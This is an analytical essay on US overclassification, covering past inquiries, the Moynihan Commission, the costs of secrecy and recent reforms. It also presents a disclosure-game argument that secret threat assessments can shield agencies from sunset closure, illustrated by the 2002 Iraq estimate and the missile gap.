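Derivative decisions outnumbered original ones by more than 800 to one in 2017, so classification depends heavily on the guides that staff work from. In fiscal 2008, 67% of the guides agencies were using had not been updated in the previous five years. In fiscal 2024, the Information Security Oversight Office visited an agency that had a fully compliant guide, but none of the employees the office interviewed used it or knew about it. Four people at that agency had the authority to make original decisions, and none had made one in nearly 15 years.

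Some employees also mark a whole document as classified without separating the sensitive paragraphs from the rest. *Rethinking Classification* gives this as one reason declassification is so hard. Reviewers then have to go through the document line by line to find what they can release.

Declassifying a document takes much more work than classifying it. In the 1950s an official who wanted to declassify a document had to consult the office that had classified it and then notify everyone who held a copy, at a time when the Defense Department was cutting administrative staff. Referrals between agencies remain a problem. Harper points out that the National Archives cannot declassify the records it holds from other agencies, so it sends them back to the agency they came from, which may send parts of them on to several more.

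Few people work mainly on declassification. In fiscal 2024, agencies across the government reported the equivalent of 1,384 full-time staff in that role, according to the Information Security Oversight Office. The largest group, 539, handled Freedom of Information requests, while 19 worked on requests connected with Congress. A committee that wanted to quote an agency's records in public before a renewal vote would depend partly on those 19.

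### Caution and concealment

The inquiries offer much more evidence that officials classify things out of caution than that they do it to hide failures. The Committee on Classified Information had heard allegations that officials used classification to cover up administrative mistakes, but it found no instances and thought the practice, if it existed, was a minor part of the problem. The sociologist Max Weber thought that officials kept secrets partly to protect their own position.

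This was a fairly weak test. The committee spoke to about fifty people in under three months, many of them in the department it was examining, and four of its five members were retired admirals or generals. Someone who had hidden a mistake would have had little reason to tell the committee. The 1947 memo on plutonium experiments shows that officials did sometimes withhold documents to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits.

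The committee did find a milder misuse, in which officials classified personnel matters and staff advice to superiors to keep them private. It accepted that staff would give less honest advice if they expected to see it in the newspapers, but it called using national security classification for this purpose an abuse. This habit could be a serious problem for a sunset review. If an inspector writes to her director that the agency's work has become pointless, her memo is staff advice and could be classified in the same way, though it may be the most useful document the agency holds.

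Forty years later, the Moynihan Commission made a stronger charge in its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations*, that officials too often used classification "to deny the public an understanding of the policymaking process". Harper goes further and accuses administrations of both parties of exploiting overclassification, though she writes as an advocate of reform and doesn't estimate how often it happens.

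Obama's rules against classifying information to hide failures can work only if people know about them. In fiscal 2024 the Information Security Oversight Office found that an agency's training for derivative classifiers left out some of the required material on these rules.

An outside reviewer who asks for the detection rate may get the same refusal from a cautious official as from a dishonest one, but the motive matters more when choosing a remedy. Better classification guides and some penalty for needless secrecy might change how cautious officials behave. These measures would do little about an official who is hiding a failure on purpose, because only someone with access to the records could discover the failure.

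### Inquiries from 1956 to 1994

Official inquiries have complained about overclassification for seventy years. In August 1956 Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson asked Charles Coolidge, a former assistant secretary, to find out how to stop leaks. Coolidge's group, the Committee on Classified Information, reported that November that the department both withheld too much and let too much out. It considered the classification system "sound in concept" and blamed poor discipline. But it also remarked that Americans rarely obey rules they think unreasonable, and gave the failure of Prohibition in the 1920s as the classic example. It wanted the secretary to deal with overclassification from the top down, appoint a director for declassification and reduce the number of people who could create Top Secret information.

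Congress had meanwhile set up a Commission on Government Security under Loyd Wright, a former president of the American Bar Association. It worked for eighteen months without a public hearing or a press release. In June 1957 it too warned that overclassification endangered national security, and it proposed abolishing the Confidential level and letting only agency heads make the original decision to classify information. But it also wanted to make unauthorized disclosure a crime, including by the press. Congress has never passed a law that broad. The Confidential level still exists, although in fiscal 2024 only four officials held original authority to classify information at that level.

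In 1958 the Moss subcommittee took the opposite approach to Wright's. After many public hearings, it wanted agencies to discipline people who overclassified. It also asked for independent review of complaints and for every classified document to carry a date for review, downgrading or declassification. Wright and Moss agreed that there was too much secrecy, but Wright's new penalties would have given officials another reason to classify when in doubt.

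Later inquiries disagreed about whether the rules or the people applying them were at fault. The Defense Department, worried about whether its security measures worked, had the physicist Frederick Seitz lead the 1970 task force. The task force concluded that the system needed "major surgery" and that technical and scientific secrets should last five years at most, with few exceptions. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger later created a commission under the retired general Richard Stilwell to look for weaknesses in security. In 1985 the commission found that decisions to classify received "little scrutiny", but it thought the policy was broadly right and that officials were carrying it out badly. It wanted to ban keeping classified documents for more than five years unless they had permanent value.

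In 1994 a Joint Security Commission, working for the defense secretary and the director of central intelligence, proposed replacing the three levels of classification with one. The Moynihan Commission, in *Rethinking Classification*, found no evidence that changing the number of levels would reduce secrecy. It noted that 71% of classified information was at the middle level, Secret, which suggests that many officials choose the middle option when unsure.

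### The Moynihan Commission

The Moynihan Commission, which reported in 1997, was only the second inquiry into government secrecy that Congress had authorized by statute, after the Wright Commission forty years earlier. Its twelve members included the conservative senator Jesse Helms, the former CIA director John Deutch and John Podesta, a Democratic official.

The commission's central idea was that secrecy is a form of government regulation, because a classification decision, like a rule, determines who may read, discuss or publish something. Agencies must normally publish their rules, and people can object to them. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out procedures for this but exempts military and foreign affairs functions. With secrecy, according to the commission's *Summary of Findings and Recommendations*, "the public cannot know the extent or the content of the regulation",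 so hardly anyone outside the agency can complain that a particular rule is unnecessary. The commission expected such a system to continue unless someone from outside intervened.

The comparison has a limit, because a rule about car brakes works just as well when everyone can read it, while publishing the date of a surprise inspection defeats the inspection's purpose. The commission accepted that some information needs strict protection, such as the identity of a source who might otherwise be killed, but it wanted to open up the process officials use to decide what to protect.

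The commission put the number of new classification actions in 1995 at 3.6 million, of which just under 400,000 were Top Secret. *Rethinking Classification* describes the total at that time as the lowest since counting began in 1979. It can't safely be compared with the 49 million derivative decisions of 2017, because classified computer networks now generate huge numbers of decisions and agencies count them inconsistently. The commission estimated that about two million federal officials and another million people in industry could classify information. It also found that the government held more than 1.5 billion pages over 25 years old that were still closed to the public. It considered some of these still sensitive but thought others no longer needed protection.

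Earlier inquiries had mostly asked officials to behave better. The commission thought this would not work without a law, so it drafted one. Its proposed statute differs in several ways from the rules Obama later set.

| | Moynihan's proposed statute (1997) | Obama's order (2009) |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for secrecy | a "demonstrable need", weighed against the benefit of disclosure | damage that an official can identify or describe |
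| Normal limit | ten years, unless the agency recertifies the information using a current risk assessment | ten years by default, but officials may choose up to 25 |
| Outer limit | 30 years, unless release would demonstrably harm a person or ongoing government activities | 25 years for historically valuable records, with nine kinds of exception |
| Who sets procedures | the president, after public notice and comment | the president |

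The ten-year limit would have helped sunset reviews. If a legislature considered renewing an agency after 12 years, officials would already have had to release the secrets from its first two years or explain why releasing them would still be dangerous. The requirement for a current risk assessment would also have forced somebody to look at the danger again. An enforcing agency could probably have used the exception for ongoing government activities to protect its current inspection methods, but it would have had more trouble using it to withhold an old estimate of how many people were breaking the ban.

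The draft also stated that it gave no authority to withhold information from Congress, and it provided for a National Declassification Center. The arrangement was modest for a commission so critical of agencies' habits, because agencies would have kept control over their own declassification decisions and could have declined to send the center their most sensitive material.

A statute might not have helped. The commission admitted that people determined to classify something would get around any definition, and the Atomic Energy Act, the only statute that already classified information, had made secrecy broader. The commission also wrote at a time when openness may have looked less risky than it was. Moynihan wrote in *Chairman's Foreword* that the age of global ideological conflict was largely past and that major war was no longer in prospect, four years before the September 11 attacks.

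Congress has largely ignored the proposal, according to Harper. But in 2009 Obama's order created one part of it, a National Declassification Center, twelve years after the commission recommended the center.

### What overclassification costs

The inquiries describe five kinds of cost. They support most of them with testimony and reasoning and very little measurement.

Secrecy can keep the government's own decision-makers from getting information they need. The 9/11 Commission concluded in 2004 that security requirements encouraged overclassification and discouraged agencies from sharing intelligence. It also observed that nobody bore the long-term consequences of classifying too much. The oversight office made a similar point about threats in its fiscal 2017 report, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Even people with clearances elsewhere in government may therefore not know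 enough to question an enforcing agency's view of the danger.

Overclassification leaves the public and most legislators unable to hold an agency to account. The Moynihan Commission's *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* adds that officials routinely leaked secrets to win policy disputes, which favored "the least scrupulous players". A supporter of renewal might leak one alarming report from an enforcing agency, while a more scrupulous colleague who knew of ten reassuring ones kept quiet. None of these inquiries measured whether secrecy helps agencies survive, which would require comparing secretive agencies with open ones of similar age and purpose to see which of them legislatures closed. The findings make it plausible that a secretive agency would outlast its usefulness, but they do not establish that this happens often.

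Even the financial cost of classification is uncertain, because agencies' figures are hard to believe. Agencies told the Information Security Oversight Office that they had spent $1.5 billion on security clearance investigations in fiscal 2021, about $714 million in 2022, about $300 million in 2023 and just over $983 million in 2024. The office could not tell whether spending had fallen and risen that sharply or whether agencies had changed how they counted it. The last government-wide total for classification costs seems to be for 2017, when those costs reached a new high. All these figures include the cost of protecting information that should be secret, so they don't show how much overclassification wastes. The Moynihan Commission gave a narrower figure, finding that the government spent over $108 million in 1992 processing Freedom of Information requests, many of which led to the release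 of little or nothing.

There is even less evidence on how overclassification affects science. Seitz's task force thought classification impeded the flow of information, and the Moynihan Commission expected openness to encourage discoveries. Neither claim is surprising, but it is very difficult to count discoveries that were never made. Secrecy clearly stopped some private research in the 1960s, when the four companies gave up their centrifuge work, though the Atomic Energy Commission would have considered that a success.

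Too many secrets may also weaken the protection of the important ones. The Committee on Classified Information explained that a mass of classified paper overloads the people who guard it, and that staff who see trivial documents marked secret become casual about all classified documents. Reporters at the time regarded the stamp with anything from indifference to "active contempt". This harm ought to worry a director most, because classifying old statistics can make the agency's inspection plans less safe.

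### Reform since 2017

The Information Security Oversight Office warned in its report for fiscal 2018 that fixing its data would take several years and need help from senior White House officials. The National Security Council's staff began an overhaul of the rules in June 2022 but had produced no new policies by the end of 2024. In August 2025 the office's director, Michael Thomas, was still writing to the president about "longstanding systemic issues of overclassification".

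Congress has considered putting the classification system into law. The U.S. Senate's *Classification Reform Act of 2023* (2023), introduced that May by Senator Mark Warner and eight colleagues from both parties, would have put the director of national intelligence in charge of improving classification and declassification across the government. It would also have given both a separate line in the president's budget, so legislators could see roughly what secrecy costs. But the director leads the intelligence agencies, which are among the heaviest users of secrecy, so critics could reasonably doubt that the office would push hard for less of it. A 2024 bill, also with support from both parties, would have moved toward a stricter definition of damage to national security.

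In September 2026 Harper called on Congress to set the classification rules itself. She also wants it to fine the leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify and reward employees who successfully challenge a classification. Each agency would have to spend the equivalent of 10% of its classification costs on declassification. The fines and rewards target the imbalance that Coolidge's committee described in 1956, which most later reforms have not addressed.

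The amount of classified material is growing. In November 2026 the Defense Department introduced a system to help manage the increase, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026). CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* describes a department proposal to let the defense secretary withhold from the public "controlled unclassified information", a broad label for sensitive but unclassified material. If Congress agreed, some defense records could stay closed even after officials had declassified them.

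The Public Interest Declassification Board, which Congress created in 2000, advises the president on what to release. The president appoints five of its nine members and congressional leaders appoint four. The board can recommend declassification but cannot order it. In May 2026 its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) drew attention to a 7,000-word summary that was still secret more than two decades after the 9/11 Commission had compiled it. The summary covered what presidents' daily intelligence briefings had told them about al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden and Afghanistan in the three years before the attacks. The commission had wanted its records opened as far as possible.

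The board had appealed to the interagency declassification panel in 2022. It explained in *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records* (2026) that it had asked for the summary because reviewing every underlying briefing would have involved a large volume of highly sensitive records at several agencies. The board wrote to President Trump on June 30, 2026, and the National Security Council then directed the panel to review the records.

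Officials released the summary on September 11, 2026, the 25th anniversary of the attacks, as the board announced in *Long-Sought 9/11 Records Now Declassified and Available to the Public* (2026). They also released the commission's interviews with five senior officials, including former CIA director George Tenet. By then, most of the people who had received the briefings were long out of office. Congress had reorganized the intelligence agencies in 2004, when the public could not yet read the summary.

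## Secret threat assessments and the argument that they protect an agency from closure

Nobody has measured whether secrecy helps agencies survive, so the case that it does rests mostly on incentives. The argument runs like this:

1. Renewal depends on evidence that the danger persists.
2. The agency or its allies hold that evidence.
3. They choose what to release.
4. They gain from renewal.
5. Outsiders cannot check the rest.
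6. Reviewers will therefore renew some agencies that full evidence would close.

An agency can use secret threat assessments to protect itself from closure without making a false statement, by releasing the alarming findings and keeping the reassuring ones classified.

### Whether renewal depends on the agency's evidence

Legislators often vote for reasons that have little to do with the danger. Section 702 lapsed during a quarrel over a voting bill, and Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission largely because of a conflict of interest that anyone could see. A member may also vote to renew an agency because it employs people in her district, or because she expects to be blamed if she votes to close it and an attack follows. Secret evidence matters most to legislators who have no such stake and want to know whether the danger remains.

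Many agencies never face a renewal vote. If the law has no expiry date, an agency continues until its opponents assemble a majority to close it, and they have little evidence to use if the agency releases nothing. A sunset date at least makes the agency ask to be renewed.

Who holds the evidence depends on the ban. The sale of a banned drug shows up in hospital records, overdose counts and street prices, which any researcher can study. A hidden weapons program in another country leaves much less for outsiders to find, and most of the satellite images and intercepted messages belong to governments. The agency may also have little choice about what to release. If its best evidence came from a foreign service, originator control may stop the director from showing it to anyone.

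### Why an agency would hold evidence back

Weber called the official secret "the specific invention of bureaucracy". Moynihan quoted the passage in a lecture, and Kerry (1997) put it into the Senate record in *Growing Intelligence Budgets*. Weber thought officials defended secrecy far beyond the areas where their work required it, and resisted a parliament's attempts to learn from its own experts. He added that they welcome an ignorant parliament only "in so far as ignorance somehow agrees with the bureaucracy's interests". An agency with frightening evidence would want the legislature to know about it, so Weber's officials would be selective about what they disclosed.

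Weber accepted confidentiality in diplomacy and for military knowledge, according to Senigaglia's *Max Weber and the Problematic Issue of Confidentiality in International Politics* (2023). For domestic administration, he wanted parliamentary committees that could inspect records and cross-examine officials, and he wanted minority parties to be able to start an inquiry. That power would be useful in a sunset review, since the majority that created an agency may not want to investigate it.

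His picture of secretive officials facing a curious parliament fits the United States of the 1990s poorly. *The Perils of Keeping Secrets*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that most of the effort to reduce secrecy in the executive branch began inside that branch, and that the legislature opposed much of it.

The economist William Niskanen described a more specific motive in 1971. In his model, the head of an agency wants the largest possible budget. The legislature knows what each level of service is worth to it, but only the agency knows what each level costs. Friedman explains in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* that the agency finds the largest program it can run for slightly less than the legislature would pay, then exaggerates the cost of anything smaller.

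Suppose 1,000 inspections a year are worth up to $100 million to a legislature and actually cost $95 million, while 500 are worth up to $80 million and actually cost $40 million. An informed legislature would choose 500, which leaves $40 million of value after costs, compared with $5 million for 1,000. If the agency claims that 500 would cost $78 million, that option seems to leave only $2 million, and the legislature buys 1,000.

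Niskanen was explaining why agencies grow, not why they survive. But an enforcing agency with a secret threat assessment may have a bigger advantage than the agencies he had in mind. The value of inspections to the legislature depends on how serious the danger is, and the legislature learns that from the agency too.

Weimer (2013), in *The Synergy of Practice and Theory*, describes the evidence for Niskanen's model as mixed. Niskanen revised the model in 1975 so that officials care about the gap between their budget and the minimum cost of doing the job. They can't take this surplus home, so they use it to make their working conditions easier, and they hide it because the legislature might cut their next budget if it knew.

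Critics attacked other parts of the model. Conybeare, in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, argued that Niskanen's result holds only if the agency can extract the full value that the legislature places on every unit of service. Miller and Moe, in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, modeled the legislature and the agency as bargaining and found that the legislature mattered more to the growth of government than budget-hungry officials did. *Budget Maximizing Governmental Agencies* (1981) compared two of Niskanen's predictions, about the demand for public services and for public employees, with existing research and found support for neither. That research dealt with government activity in general, so it is weak evidence about agencies whose records are classified.

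In 1991 Niskanen conceded that some officials are zealots for what their agency produces. Zealots are probably common in enforcing agencies, because people who join one tend to believe in the ban. An inspector who has spent fifteen years hunting for illegal laboratories may sincerely read an ambiguous report as a sign of another one. The premise that officials gain from renewal therefore doesn't depend on their being greedy. Honest zealots may also be harder to catch than cynical officials.

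### What reviewers can infer from silence

When an agency refuses to release evidence, reviewers can ask why, so the refusal does not necessarily fool them. According to the summary in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that if someone who holds evidence can prove any true claim, all the evidence comes out. Economists call this unravelling.

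Suppose the strength of an agency's evidence is a number from 0 (the danger has gone) to 1 (the danger is severe), with every value equally likely. The agency knows its number and cannot fake it. It wants reviewers to think the number is as high as possible, because its budget and powers depend on their opinion.

In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith explains the steps using students who may reveal their grades, and the same steps apply to agencies. Suppose only agencies above 0.8 release their evidence. The silent ones then average 0.4, so an agency at 0.6 looks worse than it is and would do better to release its evidence. Once every agency above 0.4 has done so, the silent ones average 0.2, and those between 0.2 and 0.4 have the same reason to release theirs. This continues until only an agency at 0 has nothing to gain, so reviewers are right to take silence as a sign that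 an agency is at 0.

Classification stops the process by giving an agency a possible innocent reason for its silence. Ronald Dye (1985), and later Jung and Kwon (1988) in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, studied company managers who may have no information and cannot prove it. The same mathematics covers an agency that has evidence but cannot lawfully release it. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, model such cases as a disclosure cost that is either zero or infinite, and only the sender knows which.

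Suppose the law bars release with probability q, regardless of how strong the evidence is, and reviewers cannot tell whether it has done so. Agencies that are free to release will do so if their evidence is above some threshold t. Two groups stay silent:

- agencies that the law has silenced, which are a share q of all agencies and have average evidence of 1/2
- free agencies that are hiding weak evidence, which are a share (1 − q)t of all agencies and have average evidence of t/2

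Reviewers who understand this will estimate a silent agency's evidence as the weighted average of the two groups:

[q/2 + (1 − q)t²/2] ÷ [q + (1 − q)t]

An agency exactly at the threshold does equally well by speaking or staying silent, so this estimate must equal t. Rearranging gives (1 − q)t² + 2qt − q = 0, and the positive solution is

t = √q / (1 + √q).

If q is 1/4, then t is 1/3. The law keeps a quarter of all agencies silent, and another quarter (3/4 × 1/3) stay silent because their evidence is weak. The average strength of the evidence is 1/2 in the first group and 1/6 in the second, so reviewers put every silent agency at 1/3.

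Suppose the reviewers close any agency that they estimate at below 0.3. An agency whose evidence is worth 0.1 would close if it released that evidence. If it stays silent, the reviewers estimate it at 1/3 and it survives. The same is true of every other agency below 0.3, and together these agencies make up 30% of the total. The reviewers therefore renew all the agencies that they wanted to close, even though they make no error in reasoning.

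Secrecy also hurts agencies with good evidence. If the law bars an agency at 0.9 from releasing anything, reviewers put it at 1/3, like the other silent agencies, and it may get a smaller budget than it deserves. If reviewers raise the closing line to 0.4, no weak agency survives, but every silent agency closes, including the one at 0.9. The law has silenced a quarter of all agencies, and 60% of those are really at 0.4 or above, so the reviewers wrongly close 15% of all agencies.

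So the argument's conclusion depends on how strict the reviewers are and how often they think the law really prevents release.

| Chance that the law bars release | How reviewers rate a silent agency | Result if they close agencies below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | close |
| 1/16 | 0.20 | close |
| 1/4 | 0.33 | renew |
| 9/16 | 0.43 | renew |

The result changes when q is 9/49, or about 18%. Overclassification matters because it gives more agencies a plausible excuse. An audit could show, without publishing any secrets, that the law genuinely barred release in 15% of cases rather than the 25% reviewers had believed. Reviewers would then put silent agencies at about 0.28 and close them.

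Outside research can also help. Jung and Kwon's model suggests that managers who had kept quiet may release information after investors learn bad news elsewhere, to show that things are not as bad as investors fear. If a university study convinced reviewers that a silent agency's evidence was worth only 0.05, an agency whose evidence was worth 0.1 would have a reason to open its files.

### How well the model fits

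A renewal vote usually offers only two options, and this can stop unravelling even without a secrecy law. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) notes that full disclosure can fail when the person deciding has only a few options and can't respond to small changes in belief. For example, with a closing line of 0.3 and no legal bar to disclosure, all agencies could stay silent. Reviewers would put them at the average of 0.5 and renew them all, so strong agencies would have no need to release their evidence. But if reviewers expect evidence and close any agency that withholds it, every agency above 0.3 will release it. Both outcomes are stable, which suggests that a legislature should announce well before the vote how it will interpret silence.

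Real people are also less suspicious than the reviewers in the model. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) reports an experiment with 324 people. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more from high guesses and receivers earned more from accurate ones. Senders revealed a 4 or 5 about 95% of the time, but most of those with a 2 said nothing. Silence earned them more because receivers guessed too high when they heard nothing.

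The receivers got no better over 45 rounds unless the researchers told them the true number after each round. Statistics on how often senders revealed each number, given late in the session, did not fully correct the error. Legislators get much worse feedback. A member who votes for renewal on a director's word may never learn what the classified assessment said, or may learn it 25 years later. Unlike the receivers, legislators have staff and political opponents to make them suspicious, so the size of the effect in a legislature is unknown.

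The model also underestimates how willing people are to disclose bad news. Bertomeu and colleagues found a good deal of bad news in companies' earnings forecasts, which the classic models cannot explain. Smith suggests that managers may disclose it to build a reputation for candor or to avoid lawsuits. An agency director who has to testify again next year may also value a reputation for candor.

A bigger problem is that reviewers cannot interpret an agency's silence if they don't know the agency is withholding something. In *Deep Secrecy*, Pozen (2010) calls a secret shallow if the public knows that officials are withholding something and can roughly guess what. A secret is deep if a small group of similar officials hides even its existence, so nobody outside the group knows to ask about it. Most secrets fall somewhere in between, depending on how many people know, what kinds of people they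 are, how much they know and how early they learn it.

An agency's annual threat assessment is usually a shallow secret, because legislators know it exists and can wonder why they aren't allowed to see it. If three senior officials commission a study that concludes the danger ended four years ago, and tell no one else, that study is a deep secret. Reviewers will not allow for a study they don't know exists, so the agency gains more from hiding it than from any refusal in the model. Publishing the titles and dates of all the agency's assessments for a sunset review would turn many deep secrets into shallow ones at little risk.

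Pozen thinks deep secrecy usually does more harm than good, though he admits this would be very difficult to test. Researchers can study deep secrets only after they have come out, and can never know how those compare with the ones still hidden.

### The October 2002 estimate on Iraq

In September 2002, senators who were about to vote on authorizing war against Iraq asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgment by the US intelligence agencies. Officials finished the classified text on October 1, after about three weeks. On October 4 the CIA published a much shorter paper for the public. Congress authorized the war a week later.

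The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence compared the two documents in its report of July 2004. The main differences were these:

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | The agencies judged that Iraq had them | Iraq had them |
| Nuclear program | Most agencies thought Iraq had restarted it; the State Department's intelligence bureau found the evidence inadequate | Most analysts thought Iraq had restarted it; no account of the State Department's dissent |
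| Aluminum tubes | The Energy Department and the State Department's bureau thought Iraq probably did not want them for enriching uranium | Some specialists had doubts; no mention of who they were |
| Drones | Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq was building them mainly to deliver chemical or biological weapons | No mention of the Air Force's doubts |

The Energy Department's doubts about the tubes deserved particular weight because the department had the government's main experts on centrifuges. Readers of the public paper could not have known that these experts were the ones who disagreed.

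The committee concluded that leaving out the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public. This is good evidence for the premise that whoever holds the secrets can choose which to release. As the argument predicts, the selection made the threat look more certain and more frightening.

But the committee also found that most of the classified estimate's main judgments overstated the underlying intelligence or lacked support in it. American search teams had found no stockpiles by then. Publishing the whole estimate would have revealed the disagreements and might have changed some votes, but most of the agencies would still have been wrong. The committee blamed a shared assumption that Iraq had the weapons, which it called groupthink, and found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their judgments. Pozen argues that small closed groups are prone to groupthink,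 so secrecy may have contributed to it, but the case doesn't establish that it did.

The case also counts against the premise that outsiders cannot check secret assessments. Members of Congress could read the classified estimate, including its dissents, before they voted. According to later press accounts, very few read more than the summary.

### The missile gap and the Soviet economy

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, many Americans feared that it would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. Senator John Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 campaign for president. President Eisenhower had secret photographs from U-2 spy planes that showed no large Soviet missile force, but the planes had covered too little of the Soviet Union to settle the question.

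In August 1960 the United States recovered film from Corona, its first successful spy satellite. That one mission photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights had. As more film arrived, fear of a Soviet lead in missiles quickly faded. A national estimate of June 1961 put the number of Soviet long-range missile launchers at 50 to 100, and another in September lowered it to 10 to 25. In October Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defense secretary, announced that the United States was well ahead. He didn't explain how he knew, and the government did not officially acknowledge its photographic satellites until 1978.

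In this case secrecy made a danger look larger than it was, which fits the argument. But the people who held the evidence did not benefit. The secrecy hurt Eisenhower, whose critics accused him of neglecting the country's defenses, and his vice president, Richard Nixon, who lost the election to Kennedy. Like the agency at 0.9 in the model, Eisenhower had a good case but could not make it.

The episode also shows that a conclusion can be less sensitive than the method behind it. Soviet leaders already knew how few missiles they had, so Gilpatric could disclose the conclusion fairly safely as long as he did not mention the cameras. An enforcing agency could often disclose its conclusions and withhold its methods too, since violators know about their own violations.

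Moynihan gave a less flattering example in the lecture that Kerry put into the record. From the mid-1960s, the intelligence agencies believed that the Soviet economy was growing considerably faster than the American one. In 1990 the president's chief economic adviser, Michael Boskin, told a Senate committee that Soviet output was only about a third of America's. The CIA had recently put it at 51%. Moynihan said that the highest published figure had been 59% and that the secret estimates were higher. He found it hard not to conclude that the CIA had acquired "an institutional interest" in the idea that the Soviets were catching up.

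That is possible, but he also acknowledged that some outside economists had made the same mistake in the early years, though they had no secret budget to defend. If the secret figures were higher than the published ones, publishing them would have made the CIA's case more alarming in the short run. Secrecy also kept outside economists from criticizing the figures, which seems the more serious loss.

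### From intelligence services to enforcing agencies

None of these disputes was about whether to close the agency that held the secrets. The 2002 vote was about a war, and the missile gap dispute was about defense spending. The cases can show that officials release secret evidence selectively, that caveats get lost on the way to the public, and that secrecy can keep a false belief from being corrected for years, but not that any of this has saved an agency from closure.

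Unlike intelligence services, enforcing agencies carry out inspections, so they have their own count of violations as well as guesses about foreign intentions, and reviewers can ask for that count. But a low count may mean either that few people break the ban or that the agency misses most of those who do, and reviewers would need the detection rate to tell which.

The Iraq case did include an enforcing agency of sorts. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 to check whether it had given up its banned weapons, and they reported their main findings in public. On March 7, 2003, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. The public report was closer to the truth than the secret estimate, but openness may not have been the reason, because the inspectors,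 unlike the analysts, had been in Iraq.

The FBI, which enforces the law against espionage, is perhaps the closest parallel in Moynihan's lecture. In December 1946 an Army codebreaker began reading messages that Soviet spies had sent to Moscow, and the FBI identified the people in them. As far as Moynihan could establish, nobody told President Truman. The public learned of the messages in 1995. The messages proved that the spying was real, so keeping them secret doesn't fit the picture of an agency that releases whatever helps it. Moynihan also thought that Soviet success in the United States was already waning when Americans began to notice it. A reviewer with the full evidence would therefore have learned both that the danger had been serious and that it was probably shrinking.

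### Replies to the argument

Defenders of secret agencies say that they can't advertise their successes. An agency that stops a weapons shipment because of a tip may have to conceal the tip to avoid losing its source. *D.C. Confidential* (2016), in a review of Moynihan's work, remarks that anyone who could refute his criticisms with truly vital secrets would, one hopes, keep quiet. This is a fair point, but an agency with no successes can say the same thing. The excuse is also weaker for old cases. A director who cannot describe last year's success may be able to describe one from fifteen years ago, and reviewers should be suspicious if she has none.

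Another reply is that secrets leak. Political parties have an incentive to expose each other, and disaffected officials talk to reporters. Sagar (2013) argues that legal, technological and political constraints have left the executive branch unable to stop leaks. Pozen adds that very deep secrets may be especially likely to leak, because an official who objects to one has few people to complain to inside the government. He gives the example of Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer who called the *New York Times* about a secret surveillance program. Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015, two years after a leak revealed it.

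Leaks are more likely to expose misconduct than to correct a threat assessment, though. People risk prison to reveal something they consider outrageous. Few would probably do so to reveal a memo that lowers the estimated number of illegal laboratories from forty to twelve, which is the sort of fact most useful to a sunset review.

Legislators can also refuse to renew an agency that shows them no evidence. This is the most practical answer to the argument, and it works well if agencies could release their evidence but choose not to. If the law forbids some of them to release it, the legislature will close useful agencies along with useless ones, like the 15% in the example. Agencies may also doubt the threat, because a legislator who votes for closure takes the blame for whatever happens next. Such threats are not always empty, though, since Congress let Section 702 lapse in 2026 despite warnings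 about the risks.

Finally, some dangers are real but unsafe to describe. Even the strongest critics of secrecy accept this. Moynihan called secrecy "at times terribly necessary" in his 1997 *Testimony of Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan*, and Hamilton said in *Prepared Statement by Congressman Lee H. Hamilton* that every member of Moynihan's commission considered it essential to diplomacy and military strategy. If an agency learns of a cheap new way to make a banned weapon, explaining its concern could tell others how to make one.

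Reviewers can usually do without instructions for making what is banned, but publishing even a number can be dangerous. If an agency knows that a foreign government has seven hidden sites, and only one man could have told it, publishing the figure might get him killed. The agency could probably say instead that there are fewer than twenty and that the total has fallen since the last review, which would be enough for most legislators to decide how to vote.

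## Secret inspection methods: what must be hidden and what a reviewer needs to know

Agencies have a better case for hiding how they inspect than for hiding how large the danger is, because violators who know how inspections work can avoid getting caught. If smugglers learn that customs officers at one port X-ray only containers from three countries, they will ship through another country.

Even a small disclosure can spoil an inspection. In 2006, undercover testers from the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the department's internal watchdog, tried to get past security at several US airports. Some airport security directors noticed and told the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers and bags. According to Defense Daily, TSA officials then sent field staff a message that revealed the testing method and described a tester. The DHS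 Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009) dates the message to April 28, 2006. Staff who know what a tester looks like can stop him because they recognize him, so the test no longer shows whether their normal screening would have caught him.

### The parts of a method

An agency that refuses to discuss its "methods" may be protecting an informant's life or only the number of inspections it carries out each year. Violators and reviewers have very different uses for these kinds of information.

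| Part of the method | What a violator gains from knowing it | What a reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| The rules | Very little, and people cannot obey rules they haven't seen | The full text |
| How often sites get an inspection | Little, if the chance is high enough to deter | The figure |
| Which site is next | Time to hide the evidence | Nothing beforehand; later, proof that the choice was random |
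| How well the tools work | It depends on what violators already believe | The figure, or a range |
| Blind spots | A safe way to break the ban | Whether serious ones exist and how long the agency has known |
| Informants | Someone to threaten or kill | How many cases depend on them and how often they are right |

The reviewer needs the least detail where secrecy matters most. A legislator can vote on renewal without knowing an informant's name or the date of the next visit. The hard cases are in the middle of the table, and economists and mathematicians have studied them for decades.

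### Inspection games

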